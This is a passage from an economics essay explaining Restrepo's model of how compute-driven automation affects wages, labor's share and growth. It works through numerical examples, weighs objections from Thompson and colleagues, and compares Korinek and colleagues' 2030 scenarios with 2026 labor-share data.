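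In both cases, Restrepo assumes that all work is bottleneck work and that each task's compute requirement drops once, from infinity to its final value. He also assumes that more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labor elsewhere. The earlier example meets these conditions if its third task is removed. Output is then √(X1·X2), each task has 100 workers, and replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 4 in task 2.

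### When compute is scarce

Suppose people know how to automate both tasks, but compute starts at zero and grows slowly. The first units all go to task 1, where each does the work of one worker, compared with a quarter of a worker in task 2. As task 1 becomes more abundant, its workers' wage falls from 0.5. The wage in task 2 rises from 0.5 because that work is now relatively scarce. When compute, Q, reaches 125, workers in task 1 earn 0.33 and those in task 2 earn 0.75, and the two groups' total pay has risen from 100 to 108.

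When Q reaches 300, the wages are 0.25 and 1. A worker in task 2 now costs as much as the four units of compute that could do the same work, so computers start doing task 2 as well. Wages then stop changing, and total pay stays at 125.

Restrepo's Proposition 7 generalizes this path. The value of compute falls steadily, total wages rise, and no group's wage jumps. Total wages approach A × Σ CEU(s)·H(s), which is 0.25 × 500 = 125 in the example. As printed, the proposition omits the factor A, which would make the limit 500.

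Under the proposition, when one group of workers can do several tasks, computers also take over those tasks in increasing order of compute requirement. Suppose all 200 workers could do either task. As compute moved into task 1, they would gradually move to task 2, and the last of them would leave task 1 when Q reached 200. Their wage would stay at 0.5 until then and rise to 1 by the time Q reached 800, when computers would start on task 2 too. In Restrepo's general case, the wage dips during each such move before rising again.

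Computers enter a task when its wage reaches A × α, so across groups, they may take over well-paid work that needs a lot of compute before badly paid work that needs little.

### When algorithms are scarce

The earlier case of partial automation, in which Q reaches 1,500 while computers can do only task 1, is a transition of this kind. When a breakthrough makes task 2 automatable, 600 units of compute move to it at once.

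| | No compute | Q = 300, both tasks automatable | Q = 1,500, before the breakthrough | Q = 1,500, after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 | 500 |
| Wage in task 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Wage in task 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total pay | 100 | 125 | 212.5 | 125 |
| Income from compute | 0 | 75 | 187.5 | 375 |

The breakthrough adds 100 to output, but the income of compute owners rises by 187.5, so total pay falls by 87.5. Compute was crowded into one task and now has a second use, which doubles its value. The first group also benefits, since its wage follows the value of compute.

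In Restrepo's Proposition 8, every breakthrough raises output, but a group's wage can jump up or down while the group still has other tasks that computers cannot do. Once computers can do the last of those tasks, the wage always drops to A × CEU. The further algorithms have fallen behind compute, the larger this drop is. If the breakthrough in the example came at a Q of 9,900, the second group's wage would fall from 5 to 1.

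Total pay is 41 percent lower than the day before, which supports Thompson and colleagues' objection about partial automation. They also cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages have historically fallen when automation mainly affected workers' most expert tasks.

Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply if algorithms are the constraint, because some workers will earn large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose theirs. He regards how to help workers share these risks as a central policy question.

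### How fast output grows

Once computers do some of every bottleneck task, output grows at the same rate as compute (Proposition 3). This is approximate while human work still matters. In the full example with three tasks, doubling compute (Q) from 4,500 raises output by 83 percent, while doubling it from 499,500 raises output by 99.8 percent.

The present economy is far from this state, and people still do most of the work on which growth depends. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet output per hour in American businesses rose by only 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

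Growth is faster if AI also does science. Restrepo adds a level of technology, Z, which multiplies everything the economy produces:

Y = Z × F

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × G

G is the amount of scientific work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. When people do the science, G is limited by the number of scientists, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the population grows. When computers do it, G grows at the rate of compute, g. For Z to grow steadily, Z^β must keep pace with G, which means that Z grows at g/β. Output then grows at

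g + g/β = g(1 + 1/β).

If compute grows by 30 percent a year and β is 2, technology grows by 15 percent and output by 45 percent (Proposition 10). Korinek and colleagues use an estimate of 3.1 for a comparable parameter, which would lower output growth to about 40 percent.

These rates would be extraordinary but constant, whereas in a growth explosion the growth rate would keep rising. In Restrepo's model, better technology makes each unit of compute more productive but does not make compute accumulate faster, and each advance requires more research than the last. An explosion would therefore need compute to grow at an ever-increasing rate, which he rules out by assumption.

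The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the economy spent a fixed share of output on new compute, at a constant cost per unit. Better technology would raise output per unit of compute, so the stock of compute would grow faster, which would speed up research. The growth rate would then keep rising until some physical constraint stopped it. Restrepo shows that AI doing science does not by itself cause a growth explosion, but his model leaves open whether one would happen if the economy could use its output to build compute.

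Scientific progress also changes the result on wages, which are flat without it. A worker in the extended model earns Z × A × CEU, so pay rises with technology, by 15 percent a year in the example. Labor's share goes to zero in both versions because output grows faster than pay.

### Dividing compute between science and production

With β equal to 2 and compute growing by 30 percent a year, output would grow by 30 percent a year if all compute went to production and by 15 percent if it all went to science. Any fixed split between the two gives 45 percent growth in the long run. The split therefore affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

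Restrepo derives the share of compute that science should receive to maximize welfare (Proposition 11):

λ* = g / [βρ + (1 + β)γg].

Here ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consuming little now and more later. If ρ is 2 percent and γ is 1, science gets 32 percent of compute. If γ is 2, it gets 16 percent, because people who will be much richer anyway have less reason to sacrifice consumption now. Science should get more than its long-run share at first if scientific knowledge starts out low relative to available compute.

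The formula describes what a planner would choose. Private firms might spend less on science, since others can often copy what they discover.

### Whether compute can keep growing

All these results assume that compute grows without limit. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will. They report that microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent from 2015 to 2018. Graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Most of the overall improvement came from spending more on hardware, and that spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

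Slower growth in compute would only delay Restrepo's end state. The greater threat is that compute stops growing because adding more isn't worth the cost. Suppose, in the two-task example, that a unit of compute costs 2 units of output to build and lasts five years. Ignoring interest, it must add at least 0.4 to output each year to pay for itself. An extra unit adds 0.5 at first, but only 0.4 once Q reaches about 56, so investors stop expanding the stock there. Computers would never do task 2, which requires a Q of 300, even though everyone knew how to automate it.

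The value of compute never falls below 0.25 a year, so if it cost less than 1.25, it would always pay for itself and the stock could grow without limit. Restrepo's second premise therefore depends on how cheap compute becomes relative to what it produces, which is why Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model the production of compute.

They also argue that some tasks may need enormous amounts of compute. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16 percent, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold, while people averaged 62 percent. That score is too old to be evidence about the models of late 2026, but the broader point that compute requirements differ enormously between tasks does not depend on it.

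People may keep doing some tasks long after computers can do them. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated that human labor would remain cost-effective in some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs may now be falling faster than that in other areas. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. In Restrepo's terms, this would cut the compute requirement by two-thirds annually. But he assumes that the requirement eventually stops falling, so better algorithms can make automation happen sooner but cannot sustain growth forever.

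### If doubling everything does not double output

A scarce resource can slow growth as well as lower wages, because production that needs it does not have constant returns to labor and compute alone. Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals. If a fixed resource received a constant 10 percent of income, 30 percent growth in compute would eventually produce only 27 percent growth in output. If other inputs were poor substitutes for the resource, growth would stop.

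Their second objection concerns consumers' preferences, which F also reflects. Constant returns therefore imply that people who become twice as rich want twice as much of everything. In practice, people spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. They may have enough of some goods, while others, such as the best seats at a concert, are valuable because few people can have them.

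A shift in spending toward health care or education would not necessarily save human jobs, because Restrepo assumes that computers can do that work too. Satiation is a more serious problem for his model. If people eventually had enough of everything, more compute would add nothing they valued, and no work would be a bottleneck to unlimited growth in his sense.

### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show how a process like Restrepo's might begin. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs. These are their results for the start of 2030, with changes measured against an economy without AI:

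| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, total labor income barely changes because the much larger economy offsets labor's smaller share. The same calculation applies in Restrepo's limit, where labor's share falls to zero.

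Workers outside the cognitive occupations resemble the example's second group before the breakthrough. Their pay rises because AI makes everything around them more plentiful but cannot do their work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. If robots became able to do physical work soon afterward, Restrepo's Proposition 8 suggests that much of this premium would disappear.

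The wage results also depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital. In the extreme scenario, under the standard assumption about capital supply, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 9.2 percent lower if the supply of capital responds weakly, and 30.1 percent higher if capital is available without limit at an unchanged return.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some ways research could speed up automation. The much larger effect in Restrepo's model arises only after computers can do every kind of scientific work.

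Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level in the extreme scenario would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, which they call an unprecedented response to technological change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks they are too pessimistic. He points out that accountants don't have to retrain as nurses, because as they retire, young people can choose nursing instead of accounting. He also proposes shifting taxes from labor to consumption. Gradual turnover would help if scarce compute slows the transition, but it would do little for people whose wages fall suddenly after a breakthrough.

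### What the 2026 data show

Labor's share of income in the United States is already at a record low, 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This series measures compensation as a share of the value that nonfarm businesses add (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The Commerce Department's broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, as reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

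These figures don't measure progress toward the extreme scenario's 45 percent, because Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, a conventional value for the United States rather than one taken from either series. AI is also probably not the main cause of the decline. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the decline to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

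Carollo and colleagues likewise find that AI's effects on the labor market are "small and somewhat mixed" so far. They see some evidence of effects on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still ahead. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it may miss more recent changes.

### Whether compute or capabilities are the constraint now

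If compute is the constraint, it should be expensive, and firms should be using people for some work that AI could do, but only for more than people cost. If capabilities are the constraint, there should be valuable work that AI cannot do at any price.

There are signs that both compute and AI capabilities limit automation. Carollo and colleagues report that demand for some data-center inputs exceeds production capacity and that memory chips have become more expensive, which suggests that compute is scarce. An electricity shortage would also make compute scarce in Restrepo's model, since he counts energy as part of compute. For much physical work, however, capabilities still seem to be the constraint, and more chips alone would not automate it.

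In office work, the time firms need to learn what AI can do and reorganize around it is a third constraint, and it may matter more than the other two. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up about 14 percent of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or only about 1.4 percent of all work. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though some of that may reflect cost rather than delay. Restrepo's model leaves out this delay because its firms adopt AI as soon as it pays, so the early transition could be slower than either of his two cases implies.
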